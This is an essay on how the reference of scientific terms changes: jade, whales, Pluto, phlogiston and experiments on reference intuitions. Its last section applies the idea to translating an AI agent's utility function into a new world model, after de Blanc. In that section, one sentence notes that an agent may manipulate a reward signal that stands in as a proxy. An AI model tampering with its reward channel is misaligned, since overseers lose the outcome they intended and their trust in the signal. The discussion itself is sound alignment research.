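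Even that rule now needs correcting. *From Fei Cui to Jadeite and Back*, published by Lotus Gemology, explains that the rock sold as jadeite is a mixture of jadeite and two related minerals, omphacite and kosmochlor, in grains too small for ordinary laboratory instruments to tell apart. In July 2023, Lotus Gemology replaced "jadeite" on its reports with "fei cui", the Chinese trade's name for the whole group. The list of minerals keeps growing because chemists classify stones by composition, whereas carvers and buyers care about how a stone looks and wears.

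Gem traders have not followed a consistent policy either. Levy repeats LaPorte's comparison of topaz and ruby. "Topaz" once applied only to a yellow stone, but when blue stones with basically the same microstructure turned up, people called them topaz too. "Ruby" stayed restricted to red stones, although stones of other colours have the same structure. People therefore adopted the shorter rule for "topaz", which has no condition about colour, and the longer rule for "ruby".

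### Lead and the question nobody argued about

Jewellers have commercial reasons for classifying stones as they do. In *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, Schloeder finds a similar choice in chemistry. In 1913 Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances, and that no chemical test could separate those that shared a place. One of them, radium G, behaved exactly like lead, but its calculated atomic weight was 206.0, while the accepted figure for lead was 207.1. Soddy said it should be called "lead", but his colleague Alexander Russell thought it was a different element that chemists could not separate from lead.

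Chemists used both ways of speaking for about ten years before settling on Soddy's, under which radium G is one isotope of lead. Schloeder finds no sign that anyone argued over what "lead" really meant. If the word's past meaning had already settled whether radium G was lead, scientists should have tried to discover the answer. He concludes that the meaning left the question open.

The silence is not conclusive, because people also leave settled questions alone when they find them unimportant. The lead that plumbers had always used gives some support to Soddy's choice. It is a mixture of isotopes, and about a quarter of it is the same isotope as radium G. Under Russell's choice, a lead pipe would have turned out to be a mixture of several elements. That would have been surprising but not absurd, since air had also turned out to be a mixture and kept its name.

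Schloeder also criticises LaPorte for calling such words vague. A vague word such as "bald" has borderline cases along a gradual scale. "Mother" has no such scale, but its use became unclear when one woman could supply an egg and another carry the child. Radium G was not halfway between lead and something else, and jadeite is not halfway between nephrite and some other stone. The idea that speakers were removing vagueness therefore does not fit these cases well, but LaPorte's main point, that speakers had to choose, does not depend on it.

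### The whale in court

Linnaeus classed whales as fish in the early editions of his *System of Nature*. In the tenth edition (1758), he moved them to a new class, the mammals, because they have lungs and warm blood and suckle their young. Aristotle had already known that whales breathe air and give milk.

Sixty years later a New York court had to decide whether the change mattered. State law required inspection of fish oil, and an inspector, James Maurice, sued Samuel Judd over a penalty on whale oil. William Sampson, one of Maurice's lawyers, dates the trial to 30 and 31 December 1818 in his 1819 report, *Is a whale a fish?* The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* summarises the arguments. Maurice's side presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture in support. For Judd, the naturalist Samuel Mitchill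 testified that a whale "is no more a fish than a man" and that only politicians and lawyers still claimed otherwise.

The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice. A contemporary report, reprinted in the Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018), joked that the whale had nearly lost his throne as "King of Fishes" but kept it with the help of "his old friends, the whalers". Judd asked for a new trial, and the legislature soon exempted whale oil from inspection.

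The law was about fish oil, and merchants might have used that phrase for whale oil whatever they thought about whales, so the jury did not have to settle what a whale is. A verdict for Maurice is therefore fairly good evidence of how people used "fish oil" but weaker evidence of how they used "fish". The legislature plainly made a decision, since it changed the rule without claiming to have discovered anything about whales.

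LaPorte's example raises two questions, whether whales are mammals and whether they are fish. It was a discovery that whales have the features Linnaeus listed for mammals. It follows that they are mammals, because Linnaeus defined the class by such features and included whales from the start. But whether whales are also *fish* depends on whether an animal can be both, and no dissection could show that. In 1818, the shortest rule for the everyday word "fish" was probably "animal that lives in water", which covers whales and also explains "shellfish" and "starfish". The zoologists' rule is longer because it has to mention gills, fins and a backbone. The shortest mapping here therefore probably preserves what most people meant, and naturalists persuaded them to adopt a longer one.

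Some people knew the zoologists' reasons and still refused to stop calling whales fish. *Trying Leviathan*, Burnett's book about the trial, begins from the passage in *Moby-Dick* where Ishmael, having heard the argument, takes "the good old fashioned ground that a whale is a fish". Ishmael is fictional, but his position is consistent. He accepts what Linnaeus found and keeps the old word, which would be a contradiction if the old meaning of "fish" had required gills.

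Zoologists have since lost their reason for excluding whales from the fish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes cladism, now the most widely accepted system of classification, which groups organisms by shared ancestry. Any group that contains a salmon, a lungfish and all the descendants of their last common ancestor also contains every land vertebrate, as well as whales. So a strict cladist must either drop "fish" as a scientific term or count both whales and people as fish. In the second case, Mitchill's sentence is still true, because whales and people are equally fish.

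### Who counts as a planet

Ancient astronomers counted seven planets, the bodies that moved against the fixed stars: the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The Copernicans removed the Sun and the Moon and added the Earth. Kitcher calls "planet" one of the most striking examples of a term whose reference changed. The short rule "Planets are bodies that orbit the Sun" misclassifies three bodies by the ancient standard. It also leaves out what the ancient word was for. Astronomers used it to pick out lights whose positions in the sky they needed to predict, and the Earth was not one of these.

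Later astronomers had to decide again as they found smaller bodies. They called Ceres a planet for decades after its discovery in 1801, but then found so many similar bodies nearby that they put them all in a separate class, the asteroids. Pluto, discovered in 1930, had a similar but slower history. Astronomers began to find other bodies in its region in 1992, and in 2005 they announced Eris, which is about 27 per cent more massive than Pluto, so it was hard to see why Pluto should count as a planet if Eris did not.

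In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union met in Prague and considered a draft definition that would have given the solar system 12 planets. Its members rejected that idea and resolved that a planet is a body that

- orbits the Sun;
- has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round;
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails the last condition. The definition passed by such a large majority that nobody counted the votes. A separate resolution, which made Pluto a "dwarf planet" and the first example of a new class of distant bodies, passed by 237 votes to 157. Members also voted down a proposal to call the other eight planets "classical planets", which would have allowed dwarf planets to count as another kind of planet.

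Several planetary scientists objected. Alan Stern, who led the *New Horizons* mission to Pluto, complained that fewer than 5 per cent of astronomers had voted, and that even Jupiter had not cleared its neighbourhood, since thousands of asteroids share its orbit. Philip Metzger and colleagues searched two centuries of publications and found only one, from 1802, that required a planet to have cleared its orbit. This is good evidence that the third condition was new, but not that earlier astronomers would have rejected it, because for most of that time they had little occasion to consider it.

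The objection about Jupiter is less damaging. In 2015 the astronomer Jean-Luc Margot proposed a test of whether a body is massive enough to clear its orbit within the Sun's lifetime. For a body of mass m, in Earth masses, at a distance a from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, the test is whether

807 m / a^(9/8)

is greater than 1. The Earth scores about 800 and Mars, the lowest of the eight planets, about 54. Pluto scores 0.03 and Ceres about 0.04. "Cleared" is a vague word, but no known body in the solar system comes near the boundary, so the candidates are sparse in Norton's sense. The formula does show that the condition depends on where a body is. If Mercury were at Pluto's distance it would score only about 0.7, and so would stop being a planet without changing in itself.

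In 2024 Margot, Brett Gladman and Tony Yang proposed a definition that uses measurable quantities and also covers planets of other stars. Under it, a planet orbits one or more stars, remnants of stars, or "failed stars" too light to burn hydrogen, and has a mass between 10²³ kilograms and 13 times that of Jupiter. Mercury's mass is 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms and Eris's is less than 0.2 × 10²³, so any lower limit between the two would give the same planets in the solar system. Stern and others prefer a geophysical definition, under which any round body that has never been a star is a planet, whatever it orbits.

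| Rule for "planet" | What it includes in the solar system |
|---|---|
| round, never a star | more than a hundred bodies, including the Moon |
| orbits the Sun and is round | the eight, Pluto, Eris, Ceres and others |
| orbits the Sun, is round, has cleared its orbit (2006) | the eight |
| orbits a star, mass within fixed limits (2024) | the eight |

The geophysical rule is the shortest, but to match the nine planets in a 1990 textbook it would need an enormous list of exceptions, while the 2006 and 2024 rules need only "and Pluto". The rule "orbits the Sun and is more than 2,350 kilometres across" yields exactly the nine with no exceptions, because Pluto is about 2,377 kilometres across and Eris about 2,326. By the measure of economy used for the other cases, this rule is easily the best, but it is certainly not what anyone in 1990 meant by "planet".

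### The order of discovery

A story invented by the philosopher Mark Wilson in 1982 shows how a choice can depend on the order in which people meet things. The people of an isolated island have a word, "bird", and have never seen an aeroplane. In one version, they first see one flying overhead and call it a great silver bird. In the other, they first find one months after it crashed in the forest, with its crew camping around it. They call it a house, and when they later see another in the air, they do not count it as a bird. The islanders begin with the same word and the same habits in both versions, and in each they think they are using the word as they always have.

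If their past usage had settled whether aeroplanes are birds, they would have been wrong in one of the two versions. Wilson thought it hadn't, because nothing in their earlier use of the word favours either answer. A critic could reply that the first group spoke too soon and would have taken the word back after examining the metal and meeting the crew. That is possible, and their response would be the best evidence. But if they looked inside and still said "bird", it is hard to see what fact about their earlier usage they would have overlooked.

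Pluto may be a real example. Astronomers knew of it for more than sixty years before they found any similar body in its region other than its moon. If they had found fifty in the 1930s, they would probably have treated Pluto as they treated Ceres, and there would have been no dispute over a ninth planet. Jade is a less clear example, because Europeans and Chinese began with different stones and ended up calling both jade.

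### Better and worse decisions

Even where past usage leaves a question open, one answer may fit that usage better than another. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*, points out that Putnam allowed for this. Putnam held that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in important physical properties, and that importance depends on our interests. He said the same of pure isotopes, and added that Kripke hated this sort of talk. So a carver who calls jadeite "jade" because it takes a polish and resists chipping as nephrite does could be following Putnam's theory rather than refuting it. A chemist with other interests could use the same theory to justify not calling jadeite "jade".

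John Dupré, reviewing LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, also appeals to people's interests. He agrees that these cases are matters for decision, but doubts LaPorte's idea that people constantly tend to make their words more precise, or that it would be good if they did. He can imagine no benefit from persuading people that birds are dinosaurs, because they seldom distinguish animals to keep up with the latest views on evolutionary history.

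In some of these cases, the purpose of the classification makes the choice fairly clear. If New York inspected oil to protect buyers from adulterated casks, the anatomy of whales had no bearing on whether whale oil needed inspection. An astronomer who studies how orbits develop needs a word for bodies that dominate their surroundings, which favours the 2006 rule. A geologist who studies mountains and ice on Pluto has more use for the geophysical rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a planet travels in an ellipse because it has mass, and that being a planet has little to do with it. So the laws of motion give no reason to prefer either definition, and each group can keep its own as long as it says which one it is using.

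Purposes can also conflict within one community, and then they do not settle which rule to adopt. Pluto's demotion bothered many people who did no research on it and had used "planet" mainly to recite a list they learned at school. For them the best rule was the list, even though it is longer than any of the definitions and cannot be used to classify newly discovered bodies.

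## Judging past scientists' meanings by later theories

After the vote on Pluto, anyone could ask astronomers whether the new definition matched what they had meant by "planet". Nobody can ask Stahl what he meant by "phlogiston", so historians need a rule for interpreting him. Philosophers have proposed several:

- *Charity* (Donald Davidson): choose the interpretation that makes speakers right about most things.
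- *Humanity* (Richard Grandy's principle, which Kitcher uses): choose the interpretation that gives speakers reasons we can understand, even if their conclusions are false.
- *Benefit of the doubt* (Hilary Putnam): if a speaker's description fits nothing because of some factual mistake, assume that the speaker would accept a reasonable correction.

In an example from Grandy, the principles of charity and humanity lead to different interpretations. Paul arrives at a party, sees a man holding a martini glass, and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. But the glass contains water, and the man is not a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Under the principle of charity, Paul is referring to the man in the garden, because that makes his remark true. Under the principle of humanity, he is referring to the man he can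 see, because he had no reason to say anything about the other one. The benefit of the doubt gives the same result as humanity, since Paul would presumably agree to change "a martini" to "a martini glass".

For Bohr's "electron" of 1913, all three rules give the same answer. Bohr was wrong about the orbits, but he gave electrons roughly the right charge and mass. Most of what he said about them was therefore true if the word referred to electrons, and hardly any of it was true if the word referred to nothing. His reasons are also easy to follow, because he was explaining the light from atoms that contained particles other physicists had already detected. Putnam himself used Bohr as an example. Hao reports his argument that Bohr would have accepted a corrected description of electrons, and in his later work did accept one.

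The rules give different results for "phlogiston". Applying charity to this word alone favours "the absence of oxygen", which makes true most of what chemists said about phlogiston in burning, smelting and breathing. This is also the most economical mapping for those cases, because a translator has to list an exception whenever a mapping makes an old statement false. Charity towards a single word therefore usually leads to the most economical mapping, so it can't provide independent evidence that this mapping preserves meaning.

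Davidson, however, applied charity to a speaker's beliefs as a whole. Stahl was right about many things, such as which fuels turn tin ash back into tin. He could have been wrong in everything he said about phlogiston and still have been right about most things. Charity applied in this way therefore doesn't determine what "phlogiston" referred to.

The answer is clearer under the principle of humanity. In Stahl's position, most of us would also have inferred from the experiment with tin ash that fuels share an ingredient. He died in 1734, decades before anyone isolated oxygen, so he had no reason to talk about its absence. The best explanation of his words is that he meant an ingredient of fuels and metals, though no such ingredient exists.

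### What makes a correction reasonable

Putnam refused to give "phlogiston" the benefit of the doubt. He thought the correction needed to make it refer to oxygen would be unreasonable, because chemists' descriptions of phlogiston were not even approximately true. Hao objects that Putnam does not explain how to distinguish a misdescription of something from a description of nothing. The success of the old theory can't be the test, since the phlogiston theory was successful too.

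Hao also discusses David Cummiskey's 1992 proposal that a rough early description refers to something real if later scientists develop it fruitfully within a successful theory that still uses the term. This works for "electron", but it depends on which words scientists happen to keep. If chemists had kept "phlogiston" as a name for negative electricity, Stahl's description would have counted as referring to something real.

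It seems better to ask how speakers could still recognise the thing once their description of it is corrected. Physicists had never used orbits to detect electrons, so when they gave up the orbits they could still find electrons by charge and mass. Chemists recognised phlogiston mainly by its supposed movements from one body to another. If we remove the claim that a substance moves, they are left with only the flames and the metals, which Lavoisier and his allies also observed.

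This test does not settle every case. Physicists expected to recognise the ether both by its waves and by its being at rest, but later theory kept only the waves. Still, the test depends on what the old scientists did, which historians can investigate without deciding whose theory was right.

### The same theory as judge and standard

Kyle Stanford and Christina McLeish have both objected to using present theories to interpret past ones. Stanford criticizes realists who say that the successful parts of old theories survive. He argues that they use present science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so the two lists are almost bound to match, whatever happened in history.

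The same thing can happen with reference. Suppose the miners believed that korr glows, soaks up daylight, grows in the rock and cures toothache. A chemist decides that the last two beliefs were not part of what "korr" meant, because they are false. She then announces that everything the miners meant by "korr" has turned out to be true. She could do this for almost any word, as long as something fits at least one of the beliefs associated with it.

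McLeish objected that Kitcher's account might make Priestley's success depend on what modern chemists have in mind. Thorsteinsson calls this the retrospection problem: later interpreters, rather than the historical actors, select the beliefs that fix a term's reference. He tries to avoid it by developing Kitcher's notion of reference potential, which he thinks could lead to a descriptivist account of theoretical terms.

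This approach could avoid part of the problem if historians used the old community's own writings to list the ways it fixed what a term refers to. Priestley's papers show that he identified dephlogisticated air both by how he had collected it and by what he thought had left it. We need later chemistry only to find out which of these descriptions fits a real substance. But such a list doesn't show which description Priestley was relying on in a particular sentence.

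Rivat wants a principle for choosing referents that works even while a theory is still in use, and his restriction to tested ranges is meant to provide one. Votsis (2011), in *The Prospective Stance in Realism*, considers the corresponding problem for realism, which is whether anyone can identify in advance the parts of a theory that will survive.

### Letting future theories fix reference

Iikawa and Sasaki (2024), in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, make the later theory part of what determines reference. Their starting point is Psillos's requirement that a referent satisfy a core causal description. By that standard Lavoisier's "oxygen" is in trouble, since he described oxygen as the source of all acids. They therefore take the core description from a later theory. Their account has two conditions, which in simplified form are:

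1. A kind term refers to something if and only if that thing alone satisfies the core causal description that the relevant future theory associates with the term.
2. An old term and a later one refer to the same thing if and only if their users share some set of descriptions, D, and the later theory's core description explains D. (Two terms can also be linked through a third.)

For oxygen, D includes the experiments that produce the gas. Modern chemists accept Lavoisier's descriptions of those experiments and can explain them by the gas's composition, so his word referred to oxygen despite his mistake about acids. Iikawa and Sasaki say the same about Priestley's name for the gas.

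Iikawa and Sasaki mainly argue that past usage does not fully determine what a word referred to. In Putnam's story of Twin Earth, people in the sixteenth century could not have distinguished water from XYZ. If only facts up to that time fixed the reference of "water", then on their account the word would have referred partly to each, and calling XYZ "water" would have been neither true nor false. They think it would have been false, and that later chemistry makes it so.

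They also consider the objection that later interpreters could never be wrong on such an account. They reply that interpreters can be wrong if the later theory's core description is false or fits several things, or if the interpreters are mistaken about what earlier speakers said and did. For example, if Lavoisier's apparatus could not have produced oxygen, modern chemists would be wrong to read his word as "oxygen". This second kind of failure is a constraint that historians can check.

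However, the account gives later speakers a great deal of freedom. The relevant theory depends on whether they are disposed to treat the two terms as referring to the same thing, and the descriptions that go into D depend on their intentions. For example, the descriptions "metals lose it when they burn" and "a calx regains it on becoming metal" are both true of electrons, and modern chemists can explain why. "Phlogiston" seems to fail the account's conditions because modern chemists aren't inclined to identify it with electrons, but we can't learn what Stahl meant from their inclinations.

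Hao objects instead that the account does not tie a term to the observed phenomena that gave scientists reason to believe in its referent. It therefore can't distinguish things scientists discovered by experiment from things they first hypothesized and later confirmed.

### Two futures for one word

Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, defended a more general view, on which later usage helps to determine what people meant earlier. One of his examples is "Grant's zebra", a name that naturalists gave in about 1820 to a kind of zebra in Kenya. A few years later they named a different-looking kind in what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later found that the two kinds interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into each other. Jackman thinks that if naturalists had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species, and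 would have said that the name had meant this all along.

Jackman argues that most philosophers already let past usage and other people's usage contribute to what a speaker means. Speakers take part in a practice that extends through time, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to end that practice at the moment of speaking. Later usage counts only if it resolves the tensions in earlier usage while keeping enough of the firmly held beliefs and applications, and if no rival resolution keeps significantly more. For example, "girl" once applied to boys as well, and Jackman treats its later restriction to females as a change of meaning. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, he adds that the later changes must be made for epistemic reasons, which excludes changes made for convenience.

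The main objection is that what a speaker meant would depend on later events. Zebras in Kenya have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe do not. If someone said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet, whether the statement was true would depend on which way the expeditions went, even though the speaker knew and intended the same things in either case.

Jackman accepts this, but denies that the speaker had both meanings at once. Only one of the futures happened, and the meaning is relative to that one. He compares this to a prediction made in 1995 that Clinton would win re-election, which was right although nothing had settled it yet. He says that if a community actually splits and its two halves use the word differently, the original speakers meant nothing determinate.

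That reply has an awkward consequence for "planet". Astronomers who follow the 2006 definition and planetary scientists who prefer the geophysical one may both keep using their own. If this counts as a split, whether "planet" had a determinate meaning in 1990 depends on whether the two groups ever agree on a definition.

The comparison with predictions is also imperfect. A prediction is about the future, so we expect its truth to depend on what happens. But we usually explain why someone said something by appealing to what they meant, and the route of a later expedition can't help explain a remark made in 1820. Jackman himself doubts that there are conclusive reasons to prefer his view to Field's, on which such a word partly refers to each candidate. Field's view is more useful for judging mappings. On Jackman's, if earlier usage leaves two mappings open, whichever one later scientists adopt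 for good reasons becomes correct, so they can't have chosen the wrong one.

### Experiments with false theories

Philosophers often support these views by appealing to what seems natural to say about a case, so psychologists and philosophers have tested what other people find natural. The most relevant experiments concern the catoblepas, which medieval writers described as a bull with a head too heavy to lift. No animal fits the description, but it arose from encounters with wildebeest.

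Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) used this story in *Ambiguous Reference* to argue that natural kind terms sometimes have a causal reading and sometimes a descriptive one, depending on the conversation. They asked participants what the word referred to and whether statements containing it were true. The answers varied with the context, and some participants seemed to contradict themselves.

Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, hoped that a better method would support the causal theory. They thought that asking people about reference tests their opinions about language more than their use of it. They rewrote the story so that early biologists had observed wildebeest directly and misdescribed them. Then they asked some participants to write what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas, and asked others to judge statements:

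| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| write what textbooks should say | 80 | 30 treated catoblepas as real, 23 as nonexistent; 27 were unclear or irrelevant |
| judge "they were real but falsely described" | 38 | 34 said true |
| judge "they did not really exist" | 40 | 33 said true |
| judge both, "real" first | 31 | 12 contradicted themselves |
| judge both, "did not exist" first | 31 | 19 contradicted themselves |
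| choose either statement or both | 40 | 22 chose only "real", 16 only "did not exist", 2 chose both |

Half of the 62 people who judged the two statements one after the other gave inconsistent answers, nearly always by accepting both. One participant in the writing task explained that catoblepas "were actually wildebeasts so there is no such thing". Yet when Devitt and Porter asked participants to rate their confidence out of 10, the average was above 8.

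This is a problem for the ambiguity theory, because people who knew that a word had two meanings should have been less sure which one to apply. Devitt and Porter conclude that some natural kind terms are probably descriptive, some causal, some ambiguous and some hybrid. They also conclude that their experiment was faulty, since participants had only just encountered the word and may not have known how to use it. They seem right about the experiment, and its faults weaken their conclusion about natural kind terms.

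Studies of familiar words have also had mixed results. In a 1996 study of "cat" and other common words by Nick Braisby and colleagues, 58 per cent of responses in one experiment and 76 per cent in another fitted the causal theory. *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (Genone and Lombrozo, 2012) found that most people used both causal and descriptive information. Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people relied more on appearance in a legal setting and more on deep structure in a scientific one. The largest of these studies, *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), had 600 participants read about new samples that looked like a familiar kind but had a different inner structure. The results did not confirm the theory that natural kind terms are ambiguous, and fitted the view that only inner structure matters.

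That last study tested a different kind of case from the catoblepas experiments. Its participants had to classify a new sample using words they knew well, such as "water", whereas the catoblepas story involves a word tied to a theory that was entirely false. The catoblepas story is much closer to the case of "phlogiston", and people's answers about it depended heavily on which sentence they read.

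The participants were modern speakers, so their answers are not evidence of what Priestley meant. But the wording of a question may influence historians too. People are likely to say "yes" when asked whether dephlogisticated air was really oxygen, and "no" when asked whether there is such a thing as dephlogisticated air. A historian who considers only one of these questions may mistake the effect of its wording for a fact about the past.

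### From reference to existence

Mallon, Machery and colleagues argue that varying intuitions are also a problem for arguments that use a theory of reference to draw conclusions about something else. Bishop and Stich had already found a gap in such arguments that would remain even if everyone's intuitions agreed. The arguments adopt a theory of reference, use it to show that a term does or does not refer, and conclude that the thing it is supposed to name does or does not exist.

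Their main example is a dispute over whether beliefs and desires exist. Suppose our everyday theory of the mind is badly wrong. Some philosophers hold that theoretical terms refer to whatever fits most of the theory, so they conclude that "belief" refers to nothing and that there are no beliefs. William Lycan prefers a causal theory of reference. He expects "belief" to refer to some inner state that we have largely misdescribed, so he concludes that beliefs exist. Both sides need the principle that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it, but neither shows that its theory of reference satisfies this principle. Kitcher leaves a similar gap when he moves from reference to truth.

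The same method would lead us to conclude that phlogiston exists or that it doesn't, depending on whether we chose a bare causal theory of reference or a strict descriptive one. Chemists did not need either theory to find out what burning metals give off and take in.

Kitcher suggested in reply that scientists argue in a similar way. In 1846 Urbain Leverrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there was another planet, and calculated where it should appear. Johann Galle found Neptune on the first evening he looked. Bishop and Stich answered that Leverrier relied on extremely well-confirmed physics, and that no theory of reference has comparable support. Testing a theory of reference on uncontroversial words such as "pig" would give it some support, but rival theories mostly agree about those words and disagree about the very ones we would want a theory of reference for.

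### Checks that do not use the successor's verdict

We can look at how people who lived through a theory change used its terms, rather than relying on the later theory to decide what they meant. When scientists abandon a theory, they may say that they were wrong about a thing or that there is no such thing. Bohr gave up his orbits and went on talking about electrons. Richard Kirwan, who had identified phlogiston with inflammable air, gave up phlogiston in 1791. He still believed in inflammable air, so he could have said that phlogiston was real but that metals don't contain it. His decision to give up phlogiston instead suggests that being an ingredient of everything that burns mattered more to the word's meaning than being inflammable air.

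Lavoisier and his allies published a new chemical vocabulary in 1787, and a chemist who joined them may have adopted their way of speaking along with their theory. A convert's testimony is therefore imperfect evidence, and it is stronger if opponents of the theory understood it the same way. Priestley was still defending phlogiston in print in 1800, and he treated Lavoisier's theory as a denial that phlogiston exists, not as a new description of it. So a convert and an opponent both thought that accepting the new theory meant giving up phlogiston.

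The other check is whether rival successor theories, including those that lost, would give the same mapping. Lavoisier, Cavendish and Ritter disagreed about the composition of the gas that Priestley had collected, but each could have taken "dephlogisticated air" to refer to it. They would not have agreed about "phlogiston". Lavoisier thought it referred to nothing, Cavendish to an ingredient of inflammable air, and a follower of Ritter could have taken it to mean negative electricity.

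"Electron" does well on this test even today. Physicists who accept David Bohm's 1952 theory think electrons have exact paths, and most other physicists deny this. Both groups use the word to mean particles with the charge and mass that Thomson and Millikan measured, so the mapping of Bohr's word doesn't depend on which group is right.

Agreement between rival theories can mislead if they all share an assumption. In 1850 every theory of mechanics in use had a single quantity called mass, so Newton's word would have had the same counterpart in all of them, and nobody would have noticed that there were two candidates. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If each rival theory has its own short mapping, as with "phlogiston", then the shortest mapping in present science may be the shortest only because of which theory won.

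## Carrying an AI's preferences into a new world model

Historians can leave open which of two quantities Newton meant by "mass", but an artificial agent that has to act on an old instruction may have to choose a reading, because different readings can lead to different actions. The agent's world model is the set of states or entities it uses to predict and evaluate the world. Its utility function assigns each state a number, higher for states it prefers. If the agent adopts a different model, the utility function has nothing to apply to until someone translates it.

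De Blanc gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature in terms of the movement of atoms, but the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. The programmers could avoid this problem by defining the utility function over the agent's inputs, such as the numbers arriving through a reward channel, since the agent receives the same kinds of input whatever it believes about their causes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers want something to happen in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. He therefore looks for a way to translate the original utility function into the new model.

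### Matching two models by what they predict

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state. The matrix Tᵃ contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action *a*, and the matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

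He wants a mapping φ that assigns each new state x a probability distribution over old states. The utility of x is then U(φ(x)), the average of the old utilities weighted by those probabilities. The mapping must depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a mapping φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of mappings makes it possible to predict with either model in place of the other:

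1. Take a state of the new model and translate it into the old one with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict the effect of an action.
3. Translate the result back with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.

The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are those that minimise

Σₐ [D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

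D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how many extra bits it takes to record what happens using a code designed for slightly wrong probabilities. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which doesn't match his description of them.) In minimum description length terms, this criterion counts the bits needed to record exceptions but not the length of the rule.

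De Blanc tests the method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares in a row. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers there are five squares. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end, though the square next to it might be barely defensible because the corridor is longer than expected.

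His program started from random values and improved them in small steps. It settled on different answers in different runs, and the best φ from ten runs was:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translated utility is 1 for the fifth square and 0 for the others, as it should be. But this goal was easy to translate, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the new squares would have utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The agent would value the middle square about half as much as the second one, even when it knew exactly where it was. This resembles Field's partial reference, since the middle square corresponds partly to each of two old squares.

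No mapping could fit perfectly, because crossing the old corridor takes three moves and crossing the new one takes four. In the new corridor, a move right from the middle square always leads to the fourth. If we predict that move through the old model, using de Blanc's figures, the fourth square gets a probability of only 0.36 and the fifth gets 0.50.

### Four rooms in a ring

The method fails in a different way if several mappings fit perfectly. Suppose a robot can move clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring of four rooms that look exactly alike, and its goal is to be in room A. Engineers then replace its mapping software with new software that learns the building from scratch and numbers the rooms 1 to 4.

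Matching A, B, C and D with 1, 2, 3 and 4 reproduces every prediction exactly, and so do the other three rotations, such as matching them with 2, 3, 4 and 1. Mirror images do not fit, because they swap the two directions. Each of the four matchings sends the robot to a different room, but all four get a perfect score of zero on de Blanc's criterion.

A neutral mapping would reflect the tie by counting each new room as a quarter of room A. But it predicts every move as a blind guess among four rooms, which adds 2 bits for each room and direction. Over four rooms, two directions and both ways of translating, the total is 32 bits. The criterion therefore ranks the neutral mapping below all four definite ones, at least three of which are wrong.

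Choosing the simplest mapping doesn't help either. "A is 1, B is 2 and so on" may look simplest only because the software happened to start numbering in a certain room. A known match between a room and its number would help. If the robot was standing in room A when the engineers replaced the software, they could record which number that room received. De Blanc's requirement that φ depend only on structure excludes this sort of evidence, although people usually rely on it to establish which room they mean.

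### When one old state becomes ten

Another difficulty came up in online discussion of de Blanc's paper. An agent believes it lives on a line with positions 0 to 9, and it prefers higher numbers, so U(x) = x. It then learns there are really 100 positions, 0 to 99, and that each old position was a block of ten. The obvious mapping φ divides the new position by ten and rounds down. The translated utility is 4 from position 40 to 49 and jumps to 5 at position 50. An agent that has reached position 90 has no reason to go further, though it originally wanted to reach the end of the line.

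The steps also affect which gambles the agent takes. Suppose it can have position 49 for certain or an even chance of 40 or 50. Under the translated utility, the certain option has a utility of 4 and the gamble has an expected utility of 4.5, so the agent gambles. A smooth utility function, (x − 4.5)/10, has the same average over each block as the old utility, but it gives 4.45 for position 49 and 4.05 for the gamble. An agent using it would choose position 49.

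De Blanc's φ can divide a new state between old ones, as it did with the middle square, so the steps are not inevitable. But his criterion doesn't determine how to smooth them here, because it compares the models one action at a time, and one time step in the old model may now correspond to ten in the new one. He leaves the problem of time steps of different sizes to others.

Smoothing is also not obviously right. If the old positions were rooms and the programmers wanted the robot in the last room, the flat steps are correct, but if they wanted it against the far wall, the steps are a mistake. The old utility function is the same in both cases, so deciding whether to smooth it requires knowing what the programmers wanted the robot for.

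### Agents that never change their model

One objection is that a properly designed agent would never face this problem. An ideal Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every hypothesis it will ever consider, all stated in one language. New evidence changes the probabilities but not the language, so a utility function stated in that language always applies.

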